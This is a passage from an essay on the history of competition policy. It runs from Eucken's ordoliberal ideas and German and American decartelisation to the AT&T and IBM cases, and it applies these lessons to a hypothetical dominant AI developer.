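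| Steady policy | Lets firms plan long investments without joining large groups for safety. |

Eucken insisted that the principles work only together. Private property without open markets, for instance, protects monopolists. The principles also led him to some radical proposals. In Eucken (2006), *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, the English translation of a 1949 essay, he argued that patents had unexpectedly encouraged monopolies and cartels, citing the Telefunken company's patents on radio tubes. He suggested that inventors might lose the right to exclude others and instead have to license an invention to every serious applicant for a reasonable fee. The patent office would set the terms if the parties could not agree. In modern terms, this is an access remedy that applies to everyone from the start, without proof of wrongdoing.

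Eucken's *regulative* principles correct faults that remain even in a competitive order. The first is to control the monopolies that survive. Another is a progressive income tax, moderate enough not to deter investment. The state should also act where firms do not pay for the damage they cause, as when a factory pollutes a river. It may also have to set minimum wages where falling pay drives poor families to offer more labour, which pushes pay down further.

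Two allies outside Freiburg, the economist Wilhelm Röpke and the sociologist Alexander Rüstow, thought that competition alone could not hold a society together. They called for a "vital policy" concerned with family life, working conditions and equal starting positions. Röpke also wanted the state to promote technologies that favour small businesses, a position close to that of Louis Brandeis, who defended independent shopkeepers on similar grounds. Such help is hard to reconcile with Eucken's principles because it is also a form of privilege.

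### Complete competition and its critics

Eucken wanted as many markets as possible to have *complete competition*, in which all buyers and sellers treat the price as given when they make their plans. A wheat farmer does this because one farm's harvest is too small to affect the price. The ideal was as much political as economic because, as a ProMarket article on interwar ordoliberalism points out, no company under complete competition has the authority to coerce anyone else.

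Eucken offered officials two ways to recognise market power. They could ask a company how it plans. A machine-maker that expects to sell at 500 marks because that is the going price probably faces competition. They could also look for behaviour that competition would make impossible. If the price of raw silk falls sharply and a firm does not cut the price of its silk goods, it probably has market power.

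Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist of Eucken's generation, considered the whole model unrealistic. He saw capitalism as a succession of temporary monopolies, each lasting until someone invents something better. Avenir Suisse applies this view to technology companies and asks whether Apple should really give up improving its products so that more firms can enter the market.

Eucken answered the charge of unrealism by maintaining that complete competition had been common in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in farming and trade but also in textiles, paper processing and machine-building. Even if he was right, this does not answer Schumpeter's point about invention, because a firm that must always accept the going price can expect little reward for a costly discovery. Later ordoliberals gave a better answer by largely dropping complete competition as a goal and keeping Böhm's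 distinction between performance and impediment. Vanberg agrees that an ideal outcome never fitted well with a theory about rules. However, a rule that prohibits only impediment does not cover a company that becomes a monopolist by performing better than everyone else. Learned Hand's exception for skill left the same gap in American law.

### Why Eucken wanted to prevent power rather than police it

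Eucken thought that a country's economic, legal and political orders depend on one another, so that a change in one alters the others. He called this the *interdependence of orders*, and it is why he regarded monopoly as more than a problem of high prices.

Economic power can displace the law. A customer with no alternative has to accept a supplier's standard contract, so an industry association can replace much of the law of sale with its own terms. Cartels also settled disputes in private tribunals, which could fine or expel members. One such tribunal punished a firm for selling below the cartel price. One of the judges was a board member of the company that managed the cartel, and had earlier negotiated with the firm over the pricing scheme. According to Kronstein and Leighton, a Berlin appeal court found nothing wrong with this in 1938.

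Firms can also use economic power to obtain favours from the state. When a strong industry obtains a tariff that keeps out foreign rivals, it has more money and better organisation with which to seek the next favour. Böhm called the result "refeudalisation", a return to a society of privileges. A coal dispute in 1931 shows how dependent the government could become on a cartel. The government wanted the Ruhr coal cartel to continue because it protected small mines from a sudden fall in prices. The cartel threatened to block its own renewal unless wages came down, and the small mines then urged the government to give in.

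Eucken concluded that the state should act against the rise of powerful groups, not just against their abuses. Supervising cartels had failed partly because abuse has to be judged against a competitive price, which nobody can observe once a cartel has suppressed competition. The Cartel Court fell back on vague ideas of good ethics. The state had also undermined its own supervisors, because its tariffs, patents and company law helped monopolies to grow. Eucken compared this to pruning wild shoots from a tree while feeding its roots. Officials who tried to restrain the monopolies had little support against the best-connected firms in the country.

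The failures of the 1920s support this argument well, at least for cartels. Prevention is harder when a firm grows on its own. A state can ban a price agreement or repeal a tariff, but none of the seven principles stops a company from outgrowing its rivals through lower costs or a better product.

### Monopolies that nobody can prevent

Eucken accepted that some monopolies would remain, such as a city gasworks, a railway, or a factory that makes all of a country's precision scales because one plant can supply the whole market. He rejected public ownership because state monopolies also overcharge, and the state would share in the profits of a monopoly it was supposed to supervise. He recalled that Germany had passed laws to protect its state railway from motor vehicles. He also did not trust workers' representatives to restrain a monopoly. A 1919 law had given them a part in running the coal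 cartel, and they often accepted higher coal prices in return for higher wages.

Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office, subject only to the law and outside the economics ministry. It would dissolve avoidable monopolies and supervise the rest. A dominant position would be enough for the office to act, and Eucken stated expressly that even a company that became a monopolist by competitive means would come under supervision. Supervising such companies would fill a gap in American law. If an AI developer took 92 per cent of a market with a superior model, Eucken's office could control its prices and make it serve every customer on equal terms.

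The standard for this supervision owes much to Leonhard Miksch, a financial journalist who wrote his qualifying thesis for a professorship, *Competition as Task* (1937), under Eucken. *Leonhard Miksch (1901-1950)* (Goldschmidt and Berndt 2003) describes how he matched each type of market to a legal regime. In his scheme, the state should leave competitive markets alone, remove obstacles where competition is achievable, and make firms behave *as if* they faced competition where it is not achievable. Eucken's version of the standard prohibited boycotts, loyalty rebates, different prices for the same product, and contract terms worse for the customer than the general law. It also required a price that matched demand to supply and just covered the cost of the last unit.

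Eucken's example was a chemical plant with a monopoly on a medicine and a correct price of 3 marks. Suppose that each extra unit costs 3 marks to make, and that customers buy 1,000 fewer units for every mark on the price:

| Price (marks) | Units sold | Income above 3 marks a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 7 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 9 | 2,000 | 12,000 |

Without regulation, the firm would charge 7 marks a unit. The office would order it to charge 3, the cost of a unit, and twice as many units would reach patients. But the office has to learn the cost from the firm, and Eucken warned that managers' figures were imprecise and needed strict checking. If the firm persuaded the office that a unit cost 5 marks, the firm would keep three-quarters of its monopoly gain.

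Fixed costs cause a second difficulty. If the plant also costs 10,000 marks a year to maintain, however much it produces, it loses 10,000 marks a year at a price of 3 marks. The price would have to rise to about 4.55 marks to break even. Many unavoidable monopolies exist because their fixed costs are high, so Eucken's formula fails where the office would need it most. It would fit an AI developer badly, since training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs very little.

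Eucken went further and said that the office might push the price below cost if the firm had neglected possible improvements. Officials would then have to judge inventions that nobody had made. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek later argued that competition is a way of discovering facts that no one would otherwise know, which implies that there is no as-if price for an official to find. Miksch partly conceded this. He did not believe in a permanently valid model and wanted officials to rely on the best economics of the day. The as-if rule works best where officials can compare similar firms, such as gasworks in different cities, and worst for a product that only one firm in the world can make.

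Miksch wanted the state to directly supervise markets with a handful of sellers, but Eucken thought this would overburden it. Eucken imagined a cement cartel that the authorities had dissolved into seven independent firms. None could crush the others by unfair means, and any that came to dominate fairly would face the monopoly office, so he expected all seven to behave almost as competitors. He seems too optimistic, because seven firms can keep prices high without any agreement by watching one another, and the office would again need to know the competitive price to catch them.

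Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, had reached similar conclusions about private power in the 1930s. He too wanted the state to disperse economic power and set stable rules for money. Vanberg finds no significant direct influence of American or British writers on the Freiburg theory, though by 1949 Eucken was citing Simons's book *Economic Policy for a Free Society* as one of the three most important on the subject. Simons died in 1946, and his colleague Aaron Director presented his ideas at the first meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947. Eucken's talk at that meeting, which Kolev and Horn have translated, shows strong parallels to Simons's ideas. But Simons thought regulators would fail to control natural monopolies such as railways, so he wanted the government to own them.

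### A state strong enough to resist

All these proposals depend on a government that can refuse favours to the firms it regulates. Rüstow called in 1932 for a strong state that would stand above economic interests, and at a conference in Paris in 1938 he warned that competition degenerates if the state neglects its duties as "policeman of the market". Eucken argued in 1932 that the German state had grown weaker as it grew larger, because each new subsidy, import quota or tariff gave some group a reason to capture the ministry that granted it. The strong state he wanted would therefore have fewer favours to hand out and be bound by rules that apply to everyone.

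Critics have given the phrase a more sinister interpretation. In 1933 the legal scholar Hermann Heller coined the term "authoritarian liberalism" for conservatives who wanted to curb parliament while freeing business from social policy, and later writers have applied it to the ordoliberals. Rahtz (2017), in *The Politics of Order*, argues that Eucken and Böhm sought to isolate the state's economic responsibilities from democratic pressure. The timing of the 1932 texts makes them harder to defend, since the Weimar Republic was collapsing and its enemies also blamed parties and interest groups.

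The ordoliberals' conduct under Hitler is only a limited guide to whether their theory gives voters too little say, because brave opponents of a dictatorship can still hold such a theory. Their conduct also varied. Böhm lost his post and his income for opposing the regime, and members of the Freiburg circles took part in the resistance and narrowly escaped execution, but Alfred Müller-Armack, who later coined "social market economy", joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

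The best reply comes from Miksch, who thought democracy was the political counterpart of a competitive market because no single participant can dictate the result in either. He argued that a parliament can control the government only if it legislates by general rules, since it cannot keep track of thousands of separate decisions by specialised agencies. General rules therefore support democracy rather than replace it. Rahtz's criticism still has some force, because an independent monopoly office and fixed principles would put some economic choices beyond an ordinary majority. Constitutional courts do the same, and most democrats accept them as long as citizens can change the constitution.

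The practical difficulty is greater, because if industry already has enough influence to win tariffs and licensed boycotts, it can also resist laws meant to reduce that influence, as Böhm would find in the long fight over West Germany's competition statute of 1957. Eucken knew that he was asking the state to fix a problem it had helped to cause, and he wrote that its own constitution needed reform before it could reliably protect competition. He died before working out what that reform would be.

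## After 1945: the belief that concentrated industry endangers democracy

### American trustbusters in Germany

In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that when a people let private power become "stronger than their democratic state itself", the result was, in essence, fascism. Franz Böhm and Walter Eucken held a similar view in Freiburg, and the war turned the idea into official policy. Senator Harley Kilgore, who chaired hearings on German cartels in the winter of 1943–44, later wrote that the cartels' money and influence had made the Nazi seizure of power possible. At Potsdam in August 1945 the Allies agreed to eliminate Germany's "excessive concentration of economic power" as soon as they could.

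The American military government gave this task to a Decartelization Branch, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. The Branch aimed to teach Germans that "political democracy cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy", as quoted in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023), a history that draws on the Branch's archives.

The Branch's main target was the chemical company IG Farben. In 1904 Bayer, BASF and Agfa had agreed to pool their businesses, and Hoechst led a rival pool. The two pools joined in 1916, and in 1925 their members merged into a single company. According to Crane's *Antitrust and Democracy* (2018), by the late 1930s Farben made all of Germany's synthetic rubber, 90 per cent of its plastics and 64 per cent of its explosives. During the war it ran a factory at Auschwitz with camp labour and supplied the gas that the SS used to murder prisoners.

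Farben's agreements with foreign companies also alarmed the Americans. Around 1930 it set up a joint research company with Standard Oil of New Jersey, the parent company that had survived the break-up of 1911. Standard had to share its patents and know-how on buna, a synthetic rubber made from coal, but Farben did not have to do the same. As Germany rearmed, Farben held back its knowledge, and Standard stalled American firms that asked for licences. When Japan cut off natural rubber from South-East Asia, American scientists were years behind on synthetic rubber. The US Justice Department prosecuted Standard, which pleaded no contest and gave up the agreements.

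The Allies seized Farben in 1945 and in 1952 divided it into Bayer, Hoechst, BASF and six smaller firms. This largely restored the companies of 1904. Standard Oil had also been divided along the lines of the businesses that formed it.

The Branch also listed about 70 other firms and cartels as possible targets, but it achieved little against them. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, refused to split up the makers of ball bearings and locomotives because he wanted Germany "off the back of the American taxpayer". James Martin, the Branch's chief, resigned in 1947 and accused American corporations of protecting their German business partners, which Clay denied. John Stedman, the secretary of an official inquiry, blamed a lack of enthusiasm among the businessmen in the military government, confusion about the programme's purpose, and weak support from the British, the French and the Germans.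 The Americans effectively closed the Branch in 1949.

Clay had far more legal authority over German companies than any peacetime government has over its own, and he did not need German votes. He still left most of the large companies alone because he thought he needed their output to rebuild the country and hold off the Soviet Union. A government that believes it needs its leading AI developer to stay ahead of a foreign rival would have a similar reason to hesitate.

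### The Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950

The Branch had more influence in Washington than in Germany. Representative Emanuel Celler read to Congress from a report to the Secretary of the Army that said German monopolies had "brought Hitler to power". Senator Estes Kefauver warned that when a few people control an economy, the public eventually takes over, and the result is either a fascist or a socialist state.

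Their law, the Celler-Kefauver Act, strengthened the merger rule in the Clayton Act in three ways. It extended the rule to purchases of factories and other assets. It made clear that the rule covered mergers between a supplier and a customer, or between firms in unrelated businesses. And it let officials act against a trend towards concentration before anyone had gained a monopoly. For about 25 years the courts upheld most of the government's challenges, even to mergers of fairly small firms. Justice Potter Stewart complained in a 1966 dissent that the only consistency he could find in these cases was that "the Government always wins".

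It is hard to know how much fascism mattered to the members who voted for the Act. The legal scholar Robert Lande thinks the dramatic speeches expressed a general wish to curb concentration, for many social and political reasons, more than a fear of imminent dictatorship. The Act does not mention democracy. It prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, so judges could later apply it without considering political power. Crane argues that the political case became tied to an economic theory that concentrated markets inevitably perform badly, and that it lost influence when economists discredited that theory in the 1970s.

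### The German compromise of 1957

In 1947 the Americans issued a law for their occupation zone that banned cartels and excessive concentrations of economic power and repealed the German cartel decree of 1923. German officials and scholars, including Böhm, then drafted a replacement under Paul Josten, a former civil servant. The Josten draft of 1949 contained much of what Eucken wanted. It banned all cartel agreements unless an independent monopoly office granted an exemption, and gave that office power over dominant firms, including the power to break them up.

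Industry fought the plan for eight years. Fritz Berg, who led the national federation of industry and had influence with Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, wanted to return to the approach of the 1920s, when the state permitted cartels and acted only against abuses. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, wanted to ban cartels. In 1954 and 1955, he and his officials pressed the Allied authorities to approve a soap cartel that Berg had praised. They expected it to fail, and Erhard hoped this would show that even a fairly flexible cartel would not solve an industry's problems.

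The cabinet had sent its bill to parliament on 13 June 1952 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*, 1952). Böhm, who entered parliament in 1953 as a Christian Democrat, proposed a stricter version, while Hermann Höcherl, from the allied Bavarian party, proposed a law against abuses only. Murach-Brand (2004), using declassified German, British and American files, describes the making of the law as a conflict between American antitrust and the continental cartel tradition.

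The Act against Restraints of Competition passed in 1957 and took effect on 1 January 1958. Erhard and Böhm won on the main principle. In *Antitrust Legislation and Policy in Germany* (1957), Ivo Schwartz observed that the bill would outlaw agreements between competitors for the first time in German economic history. A new Federal Cartel Office would enforce the ban and could prohibit abuses by dominant firms.

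But the Act allowed several kinds of cartel, including export cartels and cartels in structurally declining industries, and largely exempted sectors such as banking, farming and energy. It left out the power to break up dominant firms. Parliament also removed the 1952 bill's merger control, so companies only had to report large mergers. Cartel members could therefore still merge, as American firms had after 1890.

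Germany closed this gap in 1973. The Cartel Office could now prohibit a merger that would create or strengthen a dominant position, and the law presumed that a firm with a third of a market was dominant. However, the economics minister could override the office on grounds of public interest. Böhm and Eucken had wanted to keep such decisions away from ministers, who have to deal with industry on many other matters.

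By then a similar rule on dominant firms applied across the European Economic Community. Article 86 of the Treaty of Rome, signed in 1957, prohibited any abuse of a dominant position that affects trade between member states, and survives as Article 102 of the EU's main treaty. Hans von der Groeben, the first European commissioner for competition, came from Erhard's ministry. Scholars disagree about how far ordoliberals shaped European competition law. In *Ordoliberalism*, Cole and Hartmann use records of the committee that drafted the German Act to challenge the view that ordoliberal influence has been exaggerated.

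The European rule prohibits some conduct that American law permits. Article 86 lists "unfair purchase or selling prices" among its examples of abuse, so European officials could challenge the prices of a developer that had won its market with a better model. They would still have to work out what a fair price was, and the developer would keep its dominant position.

### Did concentrated industry help Hitler?

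Celler told Congress that monopolies had put Hitler in power. The historian Henry Turner later disputed this. He found that before 1933 big business gave most of its political money to Hitler's conservative opponents, and that only a few prominent industrialists, such as Fritz Thyssen, gave large sums to the Nazis. The Nazis had stronger support among small businessmen who felt trapped between the cartels and the trade unions. Marxist historians continued to blame big business, but most others came to accept that its links with the Nazis were weak.

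Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), tested those links using monthly share prices from April 1932 to May 1933 for 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. They classed a company as connected if one of its executives or supervisory directors had given money to the party, Hitler or Hermann Göring, or had offered political help at a crucial moment, such as by signing a petition that urged President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. One company in seven was connected by this definition. These companies were on average five times as large as the others and made up more than half of the market's value.

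Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Between 10 January and 10 March, shares in companies connected to the Nazis rose by about 7 per cent, while other shares barely moved. Ferguson and Voth put the connected companies' advantage at 5 to 8 per cent after allowing for differences such as size and dividends. These companies had done no better than others in the previous two months. Most of the gain came after 10 February, as the government suppressed the Communists and won the March election. Investors evidently expected the dictatorship to last and connected companies to do well under it.

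The definition of a connection also covers companies whose representatives met Hitler on 20 February, when he was already chancellor. Some of them may only have been trying to protect themselves under the new government. When Ferguson and Voth left out companies whose only link was that meeting, the advantage was still about 6.5 per cent.

These results show that ties to the Nazis were valuable and that many large companies had them, but not that concentration caused the dictatorship. Ferguson and Voth compared connected companies with unconnected ones, not concentrated industries with competitive ones, and a company can profit from a regime it did nothing to create. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the Niskanen Center quotes, similarly objected to using Farben's history as proof that concentration brings dictators to power. The United States is a counterexample, since it stayed a democracy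 even though General Motors, U.S. Steel and Standard Oil were all larger than Farben.

Crane (2020), in *Fascism and Monopoly*, accepts that big business mostly did not support Hitler before 1933, but argues that industrial concentration then helped him turn a weak position into total control. At first the Nazis held only three of eleven cabinet posts, and the army did not swear loyalty to Hitler personally until August 1934. In the meantime, he needed money and organisations that could carry out his policies.

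The largest companies had both. At the meeting of 20 February the industrialists promised three million marks for the election campaign, and a week later Farben paid in 400,000. Farben also owned newspapers and employed 120,000 people, and on 1 May it lined up its workers to hear Nazi speeches. From August the arms maker Krupp dismissed any worker who refused to give the Nazi salute. In the economy of small firms that Crane imagines, no firm could have offered Hitler so much, and he could have promised monopoly profits to one only by suppressing many others. He would have had to strike far more bargains, and each would have been harder to keep.

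The cartels gave the state control over whole industries. From 1933 the economics minister could force firms to join them, and a decree of 1936 made them part of the state's administration. Officials could use the cartels, which already had detailed information about their members, to fix prices and distribute raw materials. This is probably the best-supported part of Crane's argument, but it concerns agreements between firms more than their size, because many of these cartels consisted of small and medium-sized firms.

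Crane also finds that companies became less democratic internally. In 1937 and 1938 Farben absorbed 46 subsidiaries and stopped giving board members its financial reports. These changes came well after Hitler had secured power, so they look more like a result of dictatorship than a cause of it.

Concentration probably made Hitler's takeover faster and easier, but nobody can show that he would have failed without it. Crane concedes that the Nazis might have built a cartel system from nothing. The Soviet government forced some 25 million peasant households into collective farms, so a ruthless enough state can take over even a very fragmented economy. But this took Stalin several years of violence, while Hitler had most of the organisations he needed on his first day in office.

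### Lobbying after mergers in the United States

In a working democracy, companies seek influence through lobbyists and donations. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested whether American companies lobby and donate more after they merge. Their theory is that companies gain less from a political favour when they compete with one another. For example, a tariff helps every domestic producer, but competing producers pass some of the benefit on to their customers.

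Suppose that a product costs $1 a unit to make, and that its price in dollars is 13 minus the number of units sold, in millions. A tariff on imports then raises the 13 to 19. If each seller chooses the output that is most profitable for itself, the profits in millions of dollars are:

| Number of sellers | Total profit before the tariff | Total profit after | Gain for each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
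| 10 | 12 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 32 | 72 | 20 |
| 1 | 36 | 81 | 45 |

A monopolist would pay up to $45 million for the tariff. Ten rivals would gain only $15 million in total, and each would prefer that the others pay for the lobbying. But two rivals who lobbied together would gain $40 million, nearly as much as the monopolist. In this example, most of the extra incentive to lobby appears before only one firm is left.

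Cowgill and colleagues followed about 15,000 companies, mostly publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that would later merge as a single unit from the start, to compare their combined lobbying spending before and after the merger. Their first method compared these changes with spending at companies that did not merge at the time, and adjusted for revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. They found that an average merger raised lobbying spending by about $70,000 per half-year.

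But a new technology or foreign competitor might lead companies both to merge and to lobby. To address this, the second method relied on mergers coming in waves. Cowgill and colleagues predicted each company's mergers from the waves in the industries where it earned its revenue, and measured only the lobbying that went with the predicted mergers. They estimated that lobbying spending rose by $140,000 to $180,000 per half-year. Together, the two methods suggest a rise of 15 to 35 per cent. The second method is still not as good as an experiment, because whatever sets off a wave of mergers in an industry may also give its companies new reasons to lobby.

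Other results fit the theory. The increase was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, and lobbying by trade associations also rose. Mergers made companies about 1.5 percentage points more likely to set up their first lobbying office, at a time when few had one. Lobbying did not rise in the six months before a merger, so companies were probably not just seeking approval for the deal. Donations to candidates rose by only about $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and some estimates were consistent with no change.

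Cowgill and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive". They measured what companies spent on influence, not what the spending gained them, and the two can differ enormously. Ferguson and Voth cite an estimate that about $200,000 in donations from the American sugar industry brought it $1.1 billion a year. Lobbying can also inform lawmakers or support a useful safety rule.

Newer work is more theoretical. *The Polarization Effect of Monopsonistic Lobbying* (2025) models a market in which a powerful backer sets the price for politicians' support. Two politicians competing for votes would normally move to the centre, but in the model they settle a quarter of the way in from opposite ends of the political spectrum, even though the voters are not polarised. The model shows that concentrated lobbying could divide politicians, but not that it has done so anywhere.

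### Small firms and large rivals

Some evidence suggests that concentration matters less than Brandeis feared. A 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani compared American industries and found no strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying. This is compatible with the findings of Cowgill and colleagues, who studied changes at individual companies, but it makes a simple link between economic and lobbying concentration less likely. Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that companies in competitive industries tend to lobby through trade associations, while those in concentrated industries more often lobby alone. An industry of many small firms can therefore organise. Such firms may even have an advantage that spending figures don't measure, because local owners and their employees vote in every district.

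Large companies may also check one another. In 2010 big American retailers and big banks lobbied on opposite sides of a proposal to limit debit-card fees, and the retailers won. A country with several powerful companies may be safer than one with a single giant, and possibly safer than one where business is too weak to resist the government. But companies check one another only when they want different things. Rival sellers of the same product may all want a tariff or a rule that keeps out newcomers, and then each adds to the others' pressure on the government.

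### From chemical plants to an AI developer

If two frontier developers merged, the new company would probably spend more on lobbying than the two had spent separately. Cowgill and colleagues measured only the effects of mergers, so no such estimate exists for a developer that outgrows its rivals through research. Keeping two developers in the market might not help much, because if both wanted a licensing rule that shut out newcomers, they could gain almost as much from it as a monopolist would.

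German history gives more reason to fear a government that can use a dominant developer than a developer acting alone. A leader who wants to escape constitutional limits needs organisations that will obey before the army and civil service do, and one developer is easier to win over than ten. If ministries, newspapers and employers all relied on the developer's models, its managers could serve such a leader by changing software, without assembling any workers. Hitler's officials controlled many smaller firms through those firms' cartels, so splitting up the developer would help only if the parts stayed independent.

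Neither the German nor the American evidence covers a company that hardly needs workers or the state. Farben depended on 120,000 employees and on government orders, and its managers adapted to the regime but never came close to controlling it. A developer with transformative AI might do most of its work with a small staff and offer officials services they could not replace. But its data centres would be large, fixed and easy for a government to seize. A developer might gain far more power than Farben had, or lose it much faster, and no past company is a good guide to which is more likely.

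Crane concludes that ordinary antitrust law, concerned only with competition and consumers, would have stopped Farben by banning the pools of 1904 and 1916 and the merger of 1925. But such a law would not stop a developer that reached the same position by training better models. Nor could officials safely wait for the developer to misuse its position, since Crane doubts that any domestic law could have restrained Farben once it had become part of the Nazi state. The Josten draft included a power to break up dominant firms that could have applied to such a developer, but the draft never became law.

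## Breaking up and opening up large firms, and the turn to consumer welfare, 1949 to 2016

### AT&T in 1956: free patents and a closed market

Unlike the German law of 1957, the Sherman Act let courts break up a dominant firm. On 14 January 1949 the US Justice Department asked a court to break up American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), the largest private company in the world. AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones. The local telephone companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing business, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947.

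The Justice Department accused AT&T of shutting out other equipment makers through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. It wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competitors. The Defense Department objected because it relied on Bell Labs for military research and running a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the Defense Department's support, AT&T got the suit frozen during the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his attorney general asked AT&T to propose concessions "with no real injury" to itself, and AT&T offered to license its patents.

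In January 1956 the two sides settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces like a judgment. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, license later patents for a reasonable fee, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional committee later called the decree "devoid of merit". As in occupied Germany, officials had spared a company because they thought they needed it for defence.

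*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how the free patents affected later invention. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of later work. The study matched each of 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with other patents from the same year and technical class that had received as many citations up to 1949. Other companies cited the two groups about equally until 1954, then began to cite the Bell patents more in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known. The average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the decree. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

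Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for everyone else. Bell had preferred to swap licences, and newcomers had few patents to offer. General Electric, Westinghouse and two other large companies already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations did not rise. This makes it unlikely that the increase happened simply because Bell's technology had become more attractive at the time. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion, but such estimates assume that nobody would have made these inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

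Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, although 42 per cent of Bell's patents were mainly useful for telephone equipment. A rival could now copy a Bell telephone for free, but Bell's local companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. The licences helped inventors in fields where Bell did not control the customers. The ban on Bell entering other businesses also helped these inventors, because Bell could not compete with them there.

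Bell itself kept spending on research, probably because regulators let it earn a set return on its investments. An unregulated company that had to give away its discoveries might cut back on research, so the study gives only limited support to compulsory licensing of an AI model.

### The break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, alleging that Bell's local companies had refused to connect rival long-distance carriers and other makers' equipment to their networks. The Defense Department again asked for a settlement. But William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Ronald Reagan, intended to "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*. Baxter reasoned that a company barred by regulation from raising its price for local calls could still profit from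 its local monopoly by favouring its own telephones and long-distance service. He wanted to prevent this by separating the monopoly from the businesses where competition was possible.

On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven independent regional ones two years later. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now enter other industries such as computing. By 1986 the former Bell companies were buying 58 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric, down from 92 per cent in 1982. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years.

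Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared 232 technical fields where Bell had been active with 6,144 related fields where it had not. Before the break-up was announced, patenting by American inventors followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards, it rose by 19 per cent more in Bell's fields (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent), or about 1,065 patents a year. Companies that had patented before accounted for 63 per cent of the increase, so capable rivals had apparently been waiting for access to customers. Telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, which suggests that they were not just patenting a larger share of their existing work.

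Many people had feared that the break-up would harm Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed without it by combining the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's earlier record. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison, a fall of 24 per cent, but more patents that were among the most cited in their fields. The fall may be overstated, because IBM made up half of the comparison and may have patented more after the government dropped its antitrust suit against the company on the day AT&T settled.

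Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches after the break-up. In 1934 a Bell engineer had developed an answering machine, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers to make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. A company with competitors would have found it harder to hold it back.

Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise of about 15 per cent in oil-related patents after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. This evidence is weaker because they identified oil-related fields from patents of the 1930s, which may favour fields that happened to grow after 1911.

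The 1984 break-up also had drawbacks. Foreign manufacturers gained many of the new customers. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 its imports exceeded its exports by $2.6 billion. The separation did not last, and by the end of 2006 mergers had put four of the seven regional companies back under the AT&T name. The case is the best evidence that a break-up can help innovation, but Bell had a clear boundary between its local lines and everything that depended on them. A similar order would suit a company that both rents out scarce computing capacity and develops AI models, but it would be less useful against a developer whose only advantage was a better model.

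### IBM and Microsoft

On the day AT&T settled, Baxter also dropped the Justice Department's case against the computer maker IBM. The department had filed it on 17 January 1969, the last business day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, and had asked the court to break IBM up. IBM took about 70 per cent of revenue in the market for general-purpose computers. The department accused it of selling computers and software only as a package, using low-profit "fighting machines" to drive off rivals, and announcing products long before it could deliver them.

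Feder (1982) reported in *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* that the preliminaries took six years and the trial another six. One government witness testified for more than six months. In *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, Stapp (2020) partly blames the delay on the government, which kept widening the case. Baxter thought IBM might well have a monopoly, but he told reporters that "it is not a violation of Section 2 to have a monopoly position". The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) records his view that IBM had gained its market share legally and that evidence of later misconduct was very weak. After 13 years, the government faced the same exception for skill that Learned Hand had made in the Alcoa case.

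Wu (2023), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that the case changed the industry anyway. In 1968, when IBM expected the suit, its chief lawyer warned that the company could not defend selling software only with its machines. IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to offer software separately, and the company released the first 17 programs this way in June 1969. Watson later confirmed in his memoirs that his motive was legal. The software industry also needed standard computers and cheaper machines, but the threat of a lawsuit evidently helped it start sooner.

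Wu also thinks fear of the courts explains why IBM let Microsoft, then a tiny company, sell the operating system of IBM's personal computer to other manufacturers. He has less evidence for this, and the leader of the IBM team said the team bought parts and software from other companies to save time. A firm that fears a lawsuit may also compete less hard on price. Levy and Weizer, in *System Error*, argue that the IBM suit made computers more expensive.

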